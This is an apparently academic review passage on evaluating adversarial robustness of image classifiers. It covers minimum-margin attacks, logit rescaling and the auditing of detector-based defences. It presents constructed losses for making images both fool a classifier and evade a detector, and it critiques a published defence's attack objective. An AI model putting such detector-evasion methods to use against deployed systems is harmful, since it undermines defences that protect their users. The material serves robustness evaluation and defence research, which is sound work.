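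Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) present the most thorough recent alternative in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They object that AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, does not show how much more a stronger attack might find, and offers no simple way to trade accuracy against computation. Their attacks, like FAB, look for the smallest successful change to each image. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget, since an image counts as robust at any budget smaller than the change found.

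The search started with a pool of such attacks, including a version of APGD that shrinks its budget after a success and expands it after a failure. It ran on 17 classifiers and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the results most per query. This produced suites of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue later.

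Scionis and colleagues scored each suite on 13 other classifiers by how close its curve of robust accuracy came to the best the whole pool could achieve. The 12,000-query suite matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers for $\ell_1$ budgets, 12 for $\ell_2$ and 10 for $\ell_\infty$. For $\ell_2$, even the 4,000-query suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 12, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at a single budget.

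The size of the improvement depends heavily on the norm. On one ImageNet model, the score for $\ell_2$ rose from 93.67% to 98.42%, but for $\ell_\infty$ every gain was below one percentage point. The comparison is also approximate. AutoAttack doesn't produce a full curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results.

Their objection to using a single budget matters more in practice. When they ranked the models at budgets other than RobustBench's, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places for $\ell_2$, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two for $\ell_\infty$.

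## Margin losses and the minimum-margin attack

AutoAttack can use 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries on a single image. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, argue that a single attack can do nearly as well with far less computation if it measures success properly. Their minimum-margin (MM) attack uses APGD's self-adjusting step and applies one simple loss to a few wrong classes in turn. Like AutoAttack, it targets only the classifier, so a tester who wants to evade a detector has to add the detector's decision to the attack.

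### Why the true class's probability is a poor guide

Suppose an attack has produced two candidate images. The classifier labels the first correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.40 and the most likely wrong class 0.35. It mislabels the second, giving the true class 0.45 and the most likely wrong class 0.50. The cross-entropy losses are 0.92 and 0.80, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first image, even though it does not fool the classifier.

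Cross-entropy loss determines whether a prediction is correct only when the loss is low or high enough. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the model predicts it. A loss above 2.30 means that the true class has less than a tenth, so the model predicts another class. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, the model still predicts a true class with a probability of only 0.15 if the other nine classes share the rest equally, at about 0.094 each.

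Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, avoids this problem because it compares the two logits that decide the label. Croce and Hein point out that if the budget contains an adversarial example, the largest value of this loss within the budget is positive too. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), a paper on training classifiers, uses the same quantity to define a successful attack and counts a tie as a success. (Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change, is a separate thing. PGD can use their loss within a fixed budget.)

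Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, note that the margin loss is the sum of two cross-entropy terms, one that pushes the true class down and one that pulls the best rival up:

$$-\log p_y + \log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - z_y .$$

The softmax's normalising term cancels, so the two logits' gradients keep their full weight however confident the classifier is.

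### When another class is easier to reach

The maximum in this loss picks out whichever rival is ahead at the current step, and that may not be the class the attack could reach most easily. Take an image with two adjustable values, $u$ and $v$, which start at 0 and may move between −1 and 1. Suppose the true class leads rivals A and B by

$$m_A = 1 - 0.6u + 0.2v, \qquad m_B = 2 - 2.5v .$$

At the start, A is the closer rival, so the attack raises $u$ and lowers $v$. It ends at $u = 1$, $v = -1$, where the true class still leads A by 0.2 and leads B by 4.5, up from 2. An attack aimed at B would have raised $v$ to 1 and succeeded, with a margin of −0.5. Random restarts help, but only about 31% of starting points lie where B is the closer rival.

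The remedy is to attack each wrong class separately and keep the best result. Mathematically this changes nothing, because the order of two minimisations does not matter:

$$\min_{x'} \min_{t \ne y}\big[z(x')_y - z(x')_t\big] = \min_{t \ne y} \min_{x'}\big[z(x')_y - z(x')_t\big].$$

A perfect optimiser would find the same image either way, but PGD can switch from a promising class to one that is only briefly ahead. Fixing the target prevents this.

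Gowal and colleagues proposed such a multi-target loss in 2019. According to Gao and colleagues, it attracted little attention because its fixed step size sometimes made it weaker than the ordinary margin loss. Croce and Hein found clearer gains when they combined separate targets with APGD and the DLR loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, attacking nine targets did better than five restarts of the untargeted attack in 35 of 36 comparisons. For one network by Kim and Wang, robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.

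Gao and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with three losses on adversarially trained networks. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier mislabelled afterwards, including any it would have mislabelled without an attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27% | 73.60% | 41.89% | 78.78% |
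| Margin to the best rival (C&W) | 49.13% | 74.55% | 45.08% | 81.19% |
| Margin to each target in turn | 51.36% | 76.52% | 47.56% | 82.97% |

The last row uses more computation because each target gets its own 20 steps. But attacking only the highest-scoring wrong class for more steps did not close the gap. Across seven combinations of step size and step count on CIFAR-10, the C&W loss left robust accuracy between 48.45% and 49.95%, while attacking the nine wrong classes separately left it between 46.38% and 47.81%.

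### The most adversarial example and how the attack looks for it

Gao and colleagues define the most adversarial example as the image within the budget with the smallest margin:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Big(z(x')_y - \max_{i \ne y} z(x')_i\Big).$$

If even this image has a positive margin, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The attack searches for it as follows:

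1. Rank the wrong classes by the classifier's scores on the clean image, and keep the top few.
2. Starting from the clean image, take gradient steps that increase $z(x')_t - z(x')_y$ for the highest-ranked class $t$, halving the step size by APGD's rules.
3. If the classifier now mislabels the image, stop.
4. Otherwise return to the clean image and try the next class.

The MM3 version tries three classes for 20 steps each, and MM5 tries five. MM+ tries nine classes for 100 steps each, so it can take up to 900 steps, while MM3 takes at most 60.

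Stopping at the first success saves time, but the result may not be $x^*$, because a later target might have produced an even smaller margin. This doesn't affect robust accuracy against a classifier, where one error is enough, but it matters when a detector must also accept the image.

On CIFAR-10, trying only the three highest-ranked classes kept 99.13% of the success of trying all nine and took 33.58% of the time. Trying five kept 99.78% and took 55.72% of the time. The time saving grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, trying three classes kept 99.49% of the success of trying all 99 and took 3.11% of the time. With early stopping, the total time saving from target selection was 76.36% on CIFAR-10 and 98.51% on CIFAR-100.

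Ranking the classes on the clean image can miss the most effective targets. When Gao and colleagues instead ranked them on an image that PGD had already attacked, robust accuracy under three targets fell from 48.23% to 47.92%, close to the 47.81% with all nine targets. They kept the clean ranking because it needs no extra computation.

### Three per cent of which AutoAttack?

The paper's main claim is that the MM attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the computing time. The paper uses "AutoAttack" to mean the original suite, which has untargeted versions of DLR and FAB. It calls the suite with targeted versions T-AA, and Croce and Hein had made that suite the standard in 2020.

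The table gives robust accuracy and total running time for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14%, 60 s | 26.45%, 60 s | 57.68%, 166 s |
| MM3 | 46.69%, 126 s | 22.98%, 91 s | 49.15%, 332 s |
| MM5 | 46.34%, 182 s | 22.72%, 137 s | 48.69%, 587 s |
| MM+ | 46.11%, 1,421 s | 22.53%, 746 s | 47.29%, 4,431 s |
| AutoAttack, untargeted | 46.43%, 3,885 s | 23.07%, 2,187 s | 48.44%, 11,146 s |
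| AutoAttack, targeted | 46.12%, 5,970 s | 22.53%, 2,967 s | 47.36%, 25,116 s |

On CIFAR-10, MM3 took 3.2% of the untargeted suite's time and 2.1% of the targeted suite's. MM3 therefore looks faster but less accurate when compared with the targeted suite, which is the standard one. The gap in robust accuracy is 0.57 percentage points with the targeted suite and 0.26 with the untargeted suite. On SVHN, the gap is 1.79 points. MM+ matched or very slightly beat the targeted suite on all three datasets, in about a quarter of the time or less.

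These ratios also depend on how many images the attacks succeed on early. Gao and colleagues calculate that if no attack succeeds on any image, the untargeted suite takes 34 times as long as MM3 and the targeted suite takes 139 times as long.

The comparisons cover adversarially trained ResNets and public models from RobustBench, but not the kinds of defence that most often obstruct gradients. The MM attack has no gradient-free component like Square Attack to use when gradients fail. Its three targets and 20 steps would probably not be enough against Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack found far more adversarial examples than either form of APGD.

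### Whether to rescale the logits

Croce and Hein made the DLR loss independent of the logits' scale because extreme rescaling could mask the C&W loss's gradient. Gao and colleagues tested seven versions of the per-target margin on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 fixed PGD steps, and found that raw logits worked best. The last two columns compare each version with raw logits, image by image.

| Rescaling | Divisor or transformation | Successes | Only this version succeeded | Only raw logits succeeded |
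|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5,219 | | |
| Softmax | margin between probabilities | 5,172 | 4 | 51 |
| Max | $z_y$ | 5,165 | 5 | 59 |
| Sum | $z_y + z_t$ | 5,165 | 5 | 59 |
| Min-max | largest minus smallest logit | 5,121 | 3 | 101 |
| Targeted DLR | largest logit minus the mean of the third and fourth | 5,078 | 2 | 143 |
| Sigmoid | margin after a sigmoid on each logit | 4,820 | 1 | 400 |

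(The 5,219 successes amount to 52.19%, slightly above the 51.36% in the earlier comparison of losses, so the two tests probably differed in some detail.)

In exact arithmetic, multiplying a defence's logits by a constant $c > 0$ makes no difference to this attack. The margin's gradient is also multiplied by $c$, but $\ell_\infty$ PGD uses only the gradient's sign. APGD's progress checks test whether the loss has risen, which $c$ does not affect either. A constant scale alone therefore can't explain why the C&W loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on some of Croce and Hein's models.

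A divisor that varies with the image is different, because it changes the gradient's direction. Write $m = z_y - z_t$ for the margin and $D$ for the divisor. Then

$$\nabla_{x'}\!\left(-\frac{m}{D}\right) = -\frac{1}{D}\left(\nabla_{x'} m - \frac{m}{D}\,\nabla_{x'} D\right).$$

The second term is zero at the decision boundary, where $m = 0, but it can be large at the start of an attack. The table shows its effect for logits of 5, 4, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true class. Each row gives the weights on the four logits' gradients, scaled so that the class under attack has a weight of 1.

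| Loss | True class | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw margin to the second class | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability margin to the second class | −1.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Targeted DLR, second class | −0.78 | 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Raw margin to the fourth class | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Targeted DLR, fourth class | 0.25 | 0 | −1.25 | 1 |

In the last row, the DLR loss pushes the true class's logit *up*, because raising that logit also enlarges the divisor. The same happens whenever the target's logit is below the mean of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Barring ties, seven of the nine targets on CIFAR-10 start there. In the table's example, the target's logit still gets more weight than the true class's, so the target can catch up, but slowly. If a target ranked below fourth trails the true class by more than twice the divisor, the true class's logit gets the larger weight,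 and a step may even widen the gap. That would help explain DLR's poor results in a comparison limited to 20 steps.

The "max" and "sum" losses tie, which supports this emphasis on direction. Both increase with the same ratio, $z_t/z_y$, so their gradients have the same signs and PGD takes the same steps.

Scale can also matter through numerical precision, which affects cross-entropy much more than a raw margin. In single precision, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its lead is more than about 17. Its weight in the cross-entropy gradient, $p_y - 1$, is then zero while the rival's tiny weight is not, so PGD raises the rival's logit without lowering the true class's. Past a lead of about 100, the rival's weight is zero as well. A raw margin has no exponentials, so a defence would have to rescale its logits by dozens of powers of ten to cause the same failure.

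Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, correct cross-entropy's scale at each attack step. They divide the logits by the gap between the top two, multiply by a factor chosen to limit rounding error, and treat the combined scale as a constant when differentiating. On Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, whose cross-entropy gradient vanishes almost everywhere, this rescaling cut measured robust accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%. The untargeted C&W loss gave 40.07% without rescaling, and the untargeted DLR loss gave 45.10%.

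The C&W loss was stronger than DLR on all 30 models that Yu and colleagues tested, though usually by less than one point. Small logits can also be a problem for cross-entropy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, a 2021 paper, strengthened PGD against one defence by multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the loss, whereas Atzmon and colleagues' network needed its logits scaled down.

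Xie and colleagues offer the best evidence for some rescaling. They used the difference between the best rival's probability and the true class's, which corresponds to the softmax row in Gao and colleagues' test. When the best rival was chosen again at each step, this probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the raw margin on all 29 RobustBench models. The improvement averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet and was smaller on CIFAR-10.

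The two results are compatible if the rescaling mainly helps an attack choose its target class. The probability margin gives every wrong class a little weight, which may keep other classes within reach when the attack follows only the highest-scoring one. This could matter most on ImageNet, which has the most classes to overlook. An attack that tries each class separately has less need of this help. When Xie and colleagues added per-target attacks to their own on ten CIFAR-10 models, the raw, DLR and probability versions finished within 0.06 points of one another. Those per-target attacks had 100 adaptive steps per target, and their results could differ only on images that the first attack had missed.

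Raw logits are a sensible default for a per-target attack, but Croce and Hein's worst cases are a reason not to rely on them alone. Gao and colleagues themselves recommend running a strong attack with several rescalings when there is enough computing time.

### Later comparisons

Papers from 2026 still cite the MM attack. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cites it as a way to get reliable estimates with much less computation, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) repeats the attack's definition of the most adversarial example. Neither citation adds a new measurement of the attack's strength.

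The larger experiments of 2024 and 2025 tested rival single attacks but not the MM attack, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. Using one loss and 100 steps, Yu and colleagues measured 65.95% robust accuracy on a leading CIFAR-10 model, compared with 65.87% for AutoAttack, and 47.05% on a network trained by a method called MMA, compared with 39.76%. Their attack did not try separate targets, and its failure on the MMA-trained network resembles one that Croce and Hein found on a smaller MMA-trained network, where switching from untargeted to targeted DLR lowered robust accuracy from 50.26% to 41.74%.

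Xie and colleagues built their probability margin into a 100-step attack that uses only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 steps. The robust accuracy it measured was within 0.37 points of AutoAttack's on all 29 models, and it took 3% of the time. Adding a per-target APGD attack brought robust accuracy below AutoAttack's on every model, in 25% of the time. MM3 and MM+ had produced nearly the same pattern two years earlier. On adversarially trained networks, a good single attack takes far less time than AutoAttack and finds most of the same adversarial examples, and trying more target classes finds most of the rest.

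### Minimum margin and minimum norm

A minimum-margin attack makes the classifier as wrong as possible within a fixed perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB or Carlini and Wagner's, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Suppose the true class leads the next class by a margin of 3, and each unit of change reduces that margin by 1. With a budget of 8, a minimum-margin attack uses all 8 units and ends with a margin of −5, while a minimum-norm attack stops just past 3 units, with a margin just below zero.

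*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes MarginAttack, which, despite its name, searches for the smallest perturbation.

One kind of attack produces excess confidence, as PGD does, and the other leaves images close to the decision boundary, as C&W does. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found that, for images from the second kind of attack, the gap between the top two logits was far below the threshold its method uses to flag fragile predictions.

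### Adding a detector's score as a second margin

Gao and colleagues tested no detector. What follows is a construction based on their loss, not an attack whose results they reported. For a detector that accepts an image when $s(x') \le \tau$, the quantity $s(x') - \tau$ plays the same part as the classifier's margin, because a negative value means that the attacker has got past it. For each target $t$, the attacker can minimise

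$$J_t(x') = \max\left(\frac{z(x')_y - z(x')_t}{a},\ \frac{s(x') - \tau}{b}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that put the two quantities on similar scales, such as their standard deviations on clean images. If $J_t$ is negative, the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image. Any wrong class will do, so the attacker can search over targets separately and keep the best. Both conditions have to hold for the same image, however, so the loss takes the worse of the two.

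A weighted sum can fail in the same way as cross-entropy did at the start of this section. The table compares two candidate images, with $a$, $b$ and the sum's weight all set to 1.

| Classifier's margin | Detector's score minus threshold | Sum | Maximum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 | −8 | 2 | Detector rejects |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | Joint success |

Minimising the sum favours the first image, which the detector rejects, whereas minimising the maximum ranks the two images correctly. The values of $a$ and $b$ affect which gradient the attack follows at each step, but not which images count as successes, so a tester should try several values.

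This loss resembles selective gradient descent, except that it works on whichever condition is further from being met instead of always fooling the classifier first. It has the same weakness when the two gradients conflict, and a tester can apply the same orthogonal correction. If the detector's score has no useful gradient, the attack also needs BPDA or averaging over random draws.

Two of the MM attack's shortcuts also need to change. The attack should stop only when an image both fools the classifier and evades the detector, since stopping at the first wrong label would skip targets that might have done both. The ranking of targets is also less reliable, because the class that the classifier most easily confuses with the true one may be a class whose images the detector checks well, especially if the defense uses a separate detector or threshold for each class. The 99.13% figure for three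 targets came from classifiers without detectors, so a tester should first run every target on a sample of images and see how many successes three targets would have missed. On CIFAR-10, running all nine targets at 20 steps each takes at most 180 gradient steps per image through the classifier and the detector.

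## Using standard attack suites on a detector

Papers that propose a detector often include a table of robust accuracies with rows labelled "AutoAttack", "minimum margin" and "BPDA with EOT". Researchers have broken many classifiers with these methods, so the tests seem demanding, but readers can't tell from the labels whether the attacks tried to get past the detector.

### What the rows measure

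| Row | What the attack optimises | When it gives up on an image |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Losses and margins on the classifier's logits | After the first of its four attacks that fools the classifier |
| Minimum margin | The classifier's margin to one wrong class at a time | At the first misclassification |
| BPDA with EOT | Whatever loss the tester supplies | Depends on the tester's code |

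BPDA and EOT are ways of computing gradients, so the third label does not specify what objective the attack optimized. For example, the tester may have computed gradients through a denoiser but left the detector's score out of the objective.

For the first two rows, stopping early matters as much as the objective. Suppose AutoAttack's first attack fools the classifier on 950 of 1,000 images and the detector rejects all 950. The other three attacks then run on only the remaining 50. If Square Attack could have produced misclassified versions of 300 of the 950 that the detector accepts, the evaluation would miss them. Against an ordinary classifier, the AutoAttack row therefore mostly tests whether the detector recognises images from APGD on cross-entropy.

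Such a row still supports the narrow claim that the detector catches images made by someone who didn't know about it or didn't try to evade it. A low robust accuracy is also informative, because it shows that the detector fails even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

### Why AutoAttack's images are easy to detect

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily a detector can pass this test. Its detectors apply a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, and look for traces of the attack in the result. With perturbations of up to 8/255, a detector that used only the image caught 100% of AutoAttack's images on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet. A version that analysed the classifier's inner layers did about as well.

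In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues concluded that the benchmark's attacks are unrealistic. They argued that simple detectors and even people notice changes of 8/255, and that other attacks succeed about as often but are much harder to detect. They also found that gradient attacks become easier to detect at higher resolutions.

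A detector tested only at a large perturbation budget can look much better than it would against a smaller change that also fools the classifier. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) ran PGD with four different losses on CIFAR-10. Their detector's AUC was 91.9% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, but 57.1%, close to guessing, at a budget of 0.25.

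The other explanation is that the test wasn't adaptive. Nothing in AutoAttack's objective discourages unusual frequencies. Its images are easy to detect, but other images within the same 8/255 budget may not be. The frequency results are a good reason to doubt that a careful attacker would use AutoAttack's approach against a system with a detector. They don't show that the detectors are robust, and they don't undermine RobustBench's rankings, which concern classifiers that have to label every image.

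Detector papers still rely on fixed attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector that inserts a sparse autoencoder into a vision-language model. The autoencoder is a small network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from 32,768. The detector counts how many of 256 attack-related features are active and rejects the image if the count exceeds a threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate.

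The paper's main tests use three published attacks on the vision-language model, none of which tries to lower the detector's feature count. Even so, when the features were chosen using an older attack and tested on newer ones, detection fell sharply for the version that reads the layer connecting vision to language. Detection remained good for the version that reads an early vision layer. An adaptive attack would penalise the 256 features directly. Since a count has no useful gradient, the attack could penalise the sum of their activations.

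### Making a suite look for joint successes

A tester can keep most of AutoAttack but has to change what counts as a success. Carlini and Wagner's extra "adversarial" class would work only with targeted attacks on the real classes, because an untargeted attack could count it as a success to push an image into the extra class, where the detector rejects it.

Another option is to treat a rejection as a correct answer. What follows is a construction, not a published version of AutoAttack. For an image with true label $y$, leave the other logits alone and replace the true class's logit with

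$$\tilde z_y = \max\Big(z_y,\ \max_i z_i + c\,\big(s(x')-\tau\big)\Big),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that puts the detector's score on a scale similar to the logits. If the detector rejects the image, $\tilde z_y$ is the largest logit and the suite believes that its attack has failed. If the detector accepts the image, the prediction is the classifier's own.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 4, a wrong class has 6 and $c = 1$. If the detector's score is 2 above the threshold, $\tilde z_y$ is 8 and the attack continues. Once the score is 1 below the threshold, $\tilde z_y$ is 5, the wrong class wins and the suite records a success. While the image is misclassified but rejected, the margin loss is

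$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - \tilde z_y = -c\,\big(s(x')-\tau\big),$$

so the gradient lowers the detector's score and nothing else. The attack therefore behaves much like selective gradient descent, which can struggle when the two gradients conflict.

This change also fixes the early stopping, because AutoAttack passes every rejected image on to its next attack. It doesn't fix useless gradients in the detector, so the tester still needs BPDA or EOT for those. The tester also has to give the modified network each image's true label. Rejected clean images now count as correct, so the tester has to report the false-positive rate separately.

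### Keeping the worst attack for each input

When a tester runs several attacks, the usual table gives one robust accuracy for each. But an attacker can choose a different attack for every image. Let $J_{i,a}$ be 1 if attack $a$ achieves joint success on image $i$, and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ images, robust accuracy against the whole set of attacks is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a J_{i,a}.$$

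If three attacks each succeed on 20% of images, every row of the table shows 80% robust accuracy. The combined robust accuracy is 80% if they succeed on the same images and 40% if they succeed on entirely different ones.

Granese and others introduced a similar rule for detectors in 2022, in a framework called MEAD. They run many attacks on each image, which they call a multi-armed attack, and discard the versions that don't fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for an image only if it catches all the remaining versions. This gives the detector's worst-case performance on images for which at least one attack fools the classifier, so it measures detection and not joint success.

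Granese and colleagues used three related gradient attacks: PGD, PGD without its random start, and the one-step FGSM. They ran each with four losses: cross-entropy, two that push the predicted probabilities away from those of the clean image, and Gini impurity, which spreads probability across classes and so produces less confident predictions. Images made with different losses differ enough that a small network trained to detect the Gini version detected none of the images made with one of the other losses.

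The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for two detectors. NSS flags images whose pixel statistics are unusual for natural images. The combined detector from Granese and colleagues merges four small networks that take only the classifier's logits as input. Each network is trained on PGD images made with a different loss.

| Attacks | NSS | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| About 8/255, most effective single attack | 88.2% | 89.2% |
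| About 8/255, all 12 at once | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| About 32/255, most effective of the 12 gradient attacks | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| About 32/255, Square Attack alone | 9.4% | 91.2% |
| About 32/255, all 13 at once | 9.4% | 88.9% |

At 8/255, taking the worst case for each image lowered the AUC to 5 to 7 points below that of the most effective single attack, so different attacks evaded detection on different images. At 32/255, however, Square Attack alone caused the collapse of NSS, and the 12 gradient attacks added nothing. Adding one attack of a different kind reduced detection far more than adding variations of PGD.

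The combined detector's 79.5-point advantage holds for this set of attacks, but it comes from one attack at a perturbation budget four times the usual one. At 8/255, the two detectors were almost equal.

Granese and colleagues combine the four networks using weights chosen separately for each image, so that the combined probability's largest disagreement with any of the four is as small as possible. They derive this rule by assuming that the defender already has a good detector for every attack available to the attacker. In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024), they also bound the error on an unfamiliar attack, but the bound grows as the new attack's images differ more in distribution from those of the old attacks. It therefore guarantees little against an adaptive attacker, who can choose images unlike the ones the detectors learned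 from.

The multi-armed attacks above use no information about the detector. Granese and colleagues suggest that such attacks may do as much damage as adaptive ones while requiring less knowledge. The NSS result shows that this can happen, but only if the set includes the right attack. Granese and colleagues also tried several adaptive attacks at once, adding the detectors to the objective with weights of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. These attacks harmed the combined detector most at the smallest weight. Attacking all four networks together also worked better than attacking them one at a time, as expected when the system uses all four.

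### A defence that detects and then denoises

*One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector to decide which images to clean. It is a useful case because it includes all three attacks from the opening table. The figures below come from its preprint, *DDAD*.

The detector judges a batch of 100 images. It compares the batch $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with clean reference images $z_1, \dots, z_n$, using a kernel $k$ that measures how similar two images are, and estimates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

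$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\big[k(x_i,x_j) + k(z_i,z_j) - k(x_i,z_j) - k(z_i,x_j)\big].$$

The estimate is large when images resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. The kernel compares the images and the classifier's features from just before its last layer. Zhang and colleagues train the kernel to separate clean batches from attacked ones by maximising the discrepancy divided by its standard deviation.

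If the discrepancy is below a threshold, the classifier labels the batch directly. Otherwise a denoising network cleans the images first. The system never rejects an image, so an attack succeeds whenever the final label is wrong, and the only harm from a false alarm is the accuracy lost in denoising.

The attacks play different parts in the evaluation. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the system labels 94.16% of clean images correctly.

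| Attack | Use | Does it take the detector into account? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | Trains the detector and the denoiser | No | not a test |
| PGD with EOT | Main test | Yes, through the objective discussed below | 67.53% |
| AutoAttack | Second test | Described as adaptive | 72.21% |
| BPDA with EOT | Additional test | Existing code with default settings | 87.13% |
| PGD with EOT on other classifiers | Transfer test | No access to the defended classifier | 80.8% to 81.5% |

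Zhang and colleagues trained their defence on the minimum-margin attack so that the test attacks would be new to it. They describe the minimum-margin attack as very different from PGD and AutoAttack, but it is a gradient attack that uses APGD's step rule, and they ran it at the same 8/255 budget. The tests therefore show that the defence generalises between fairly similar attacks.

The BPDA result would be misleading on its own. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so the attacker can use exact gradients instead of approximating them, and PGD with exact gradients lowered accuracy by almost 20 points more than BPDA did. Zhang and colleagues rightly use the PGD result in their main comparison, where it is higher than the 63.38% of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size and the 55.82% of the best purifier. On ImageNet at 4/255, they report 53.85%, compared with 42.15%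 for the best purifier.

How much these figures mean depends on the main attack's objective. As printed, each step *raises*

$$\mathrm{MMD}(x', x) + 0.01\, L(x', y).$$

An attacker who wants the batch to pass as clean should subtract the first term. With a plus sign, the attack pushes the batch further from the clean images and so towards the denoiser. The printed attack also assumes a threshold of 0.05, although the defence used 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. These discrepancies are a reason to rerun the experiment with the sign reversed, but they don't prove that it was wrong, because the code may differ from the printed algorithm.

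The ImageNet results show how much could depend on that sign.

| Detection threshold | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 and 0.015 | 76.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.020 (chosen) and 0.025 | 78.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.030, 0.040 and 0.050 | 78.61% | 0.46% |

Accuracy falls to almost nothing as the threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.030, presumably because the attacked batches have discrepancies in that range and so start to skip denoising. If so, an attacker would have to lower the discrepancy by at most a third to get below the chosen threshold of 0.020. An attack designed to raise the discrepancy can't show whether this is possible.

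Zhang and colleagues have a theoretical reason to think it would be hard. For a classifier with two classes, they prove that

$$\text{error on attacked images} \le \text{error on clean images} + d,$$

where $d$ measures how far the distribution of attacked images is from that of clean ones. To evade the detector, they argue, an attacker must reduce this distance, and that limits the damage the attack can do.

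The argument has a gap because the detector measures only the differences that its kernel picks up, whereas the distance $d$ reflects every difference between the two distributions, however subtle, and can be as large as 2. Attacked images can therefore score low on the detector while $d$ stays large enough for the bound to allow any error rate. The ImageNet table suggests that this happens, since batches with a discrepancy below 0.030 left the classifier with less than 1% accuracy. *USAD* makes the related criticism that MMD can miss the abnormal spread of attacked images' features.

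The $\ell_2$ results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the attack was weak. At an attack budget of 0.5, accuracy was 73.40% with a detection threshold of 0.10 and 84.38% with the chosen threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold sends more attacked batches straight to a classifier that has little robustness, so it should not make the system much harder to attack. The main comparison uses the 84.38% figure. At 73.40%, the defence would rank below the purifier that it narrowly beats.

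Zhang and colleagues also removed the detector and denoised every batch. Accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack was 71.76%, about 4 points higher than with the detector, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.16% to 85.07%. The detector spares clean images from unnecessary denoising, but it adds no robustness in this test and gives the attacker a second component to attack.

An attacker can also hide a few attacked images in a mostly clean batch. When attacked images made up 10% of each batch, overall accuracy was 91.22%. If the clean images kept their usual accuracy of 94.16%, they contributed 84.7 points of that total, so the system labelled about 65% of the attacked images correctly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the detector tends to treat such batches as clean. If so, the attacker should target the undefended classifier, which would probably mislabel nearly all of the attacked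 images. Overall accuracy would still be about 85%.

This matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues suggest holding users' images in a queue until there are enough to test. One attacker's image could then share a batch with dozens of clean images from other users.

Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the detector would limit the damage when an attacked batch gets through. Zhang and colleagues tried four such classifiers. On batches made up entirely of attacked images, adding the detector and denoiser raised accuracy by about 1 to 5 percentage points, to between 46% and 52%. This gain is smaller than in the main results, but it depends less on the detector catching the attack.

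### How much of the work a program can do

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen case studies that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken every defence. A program can easily run several attacks, continue until an image both fools the classifier and evades the detector, and keep the worst result for each image. Noticing a reversed sign, or a batch that can hide a single image, requires reading the defence, which is harder to automate.

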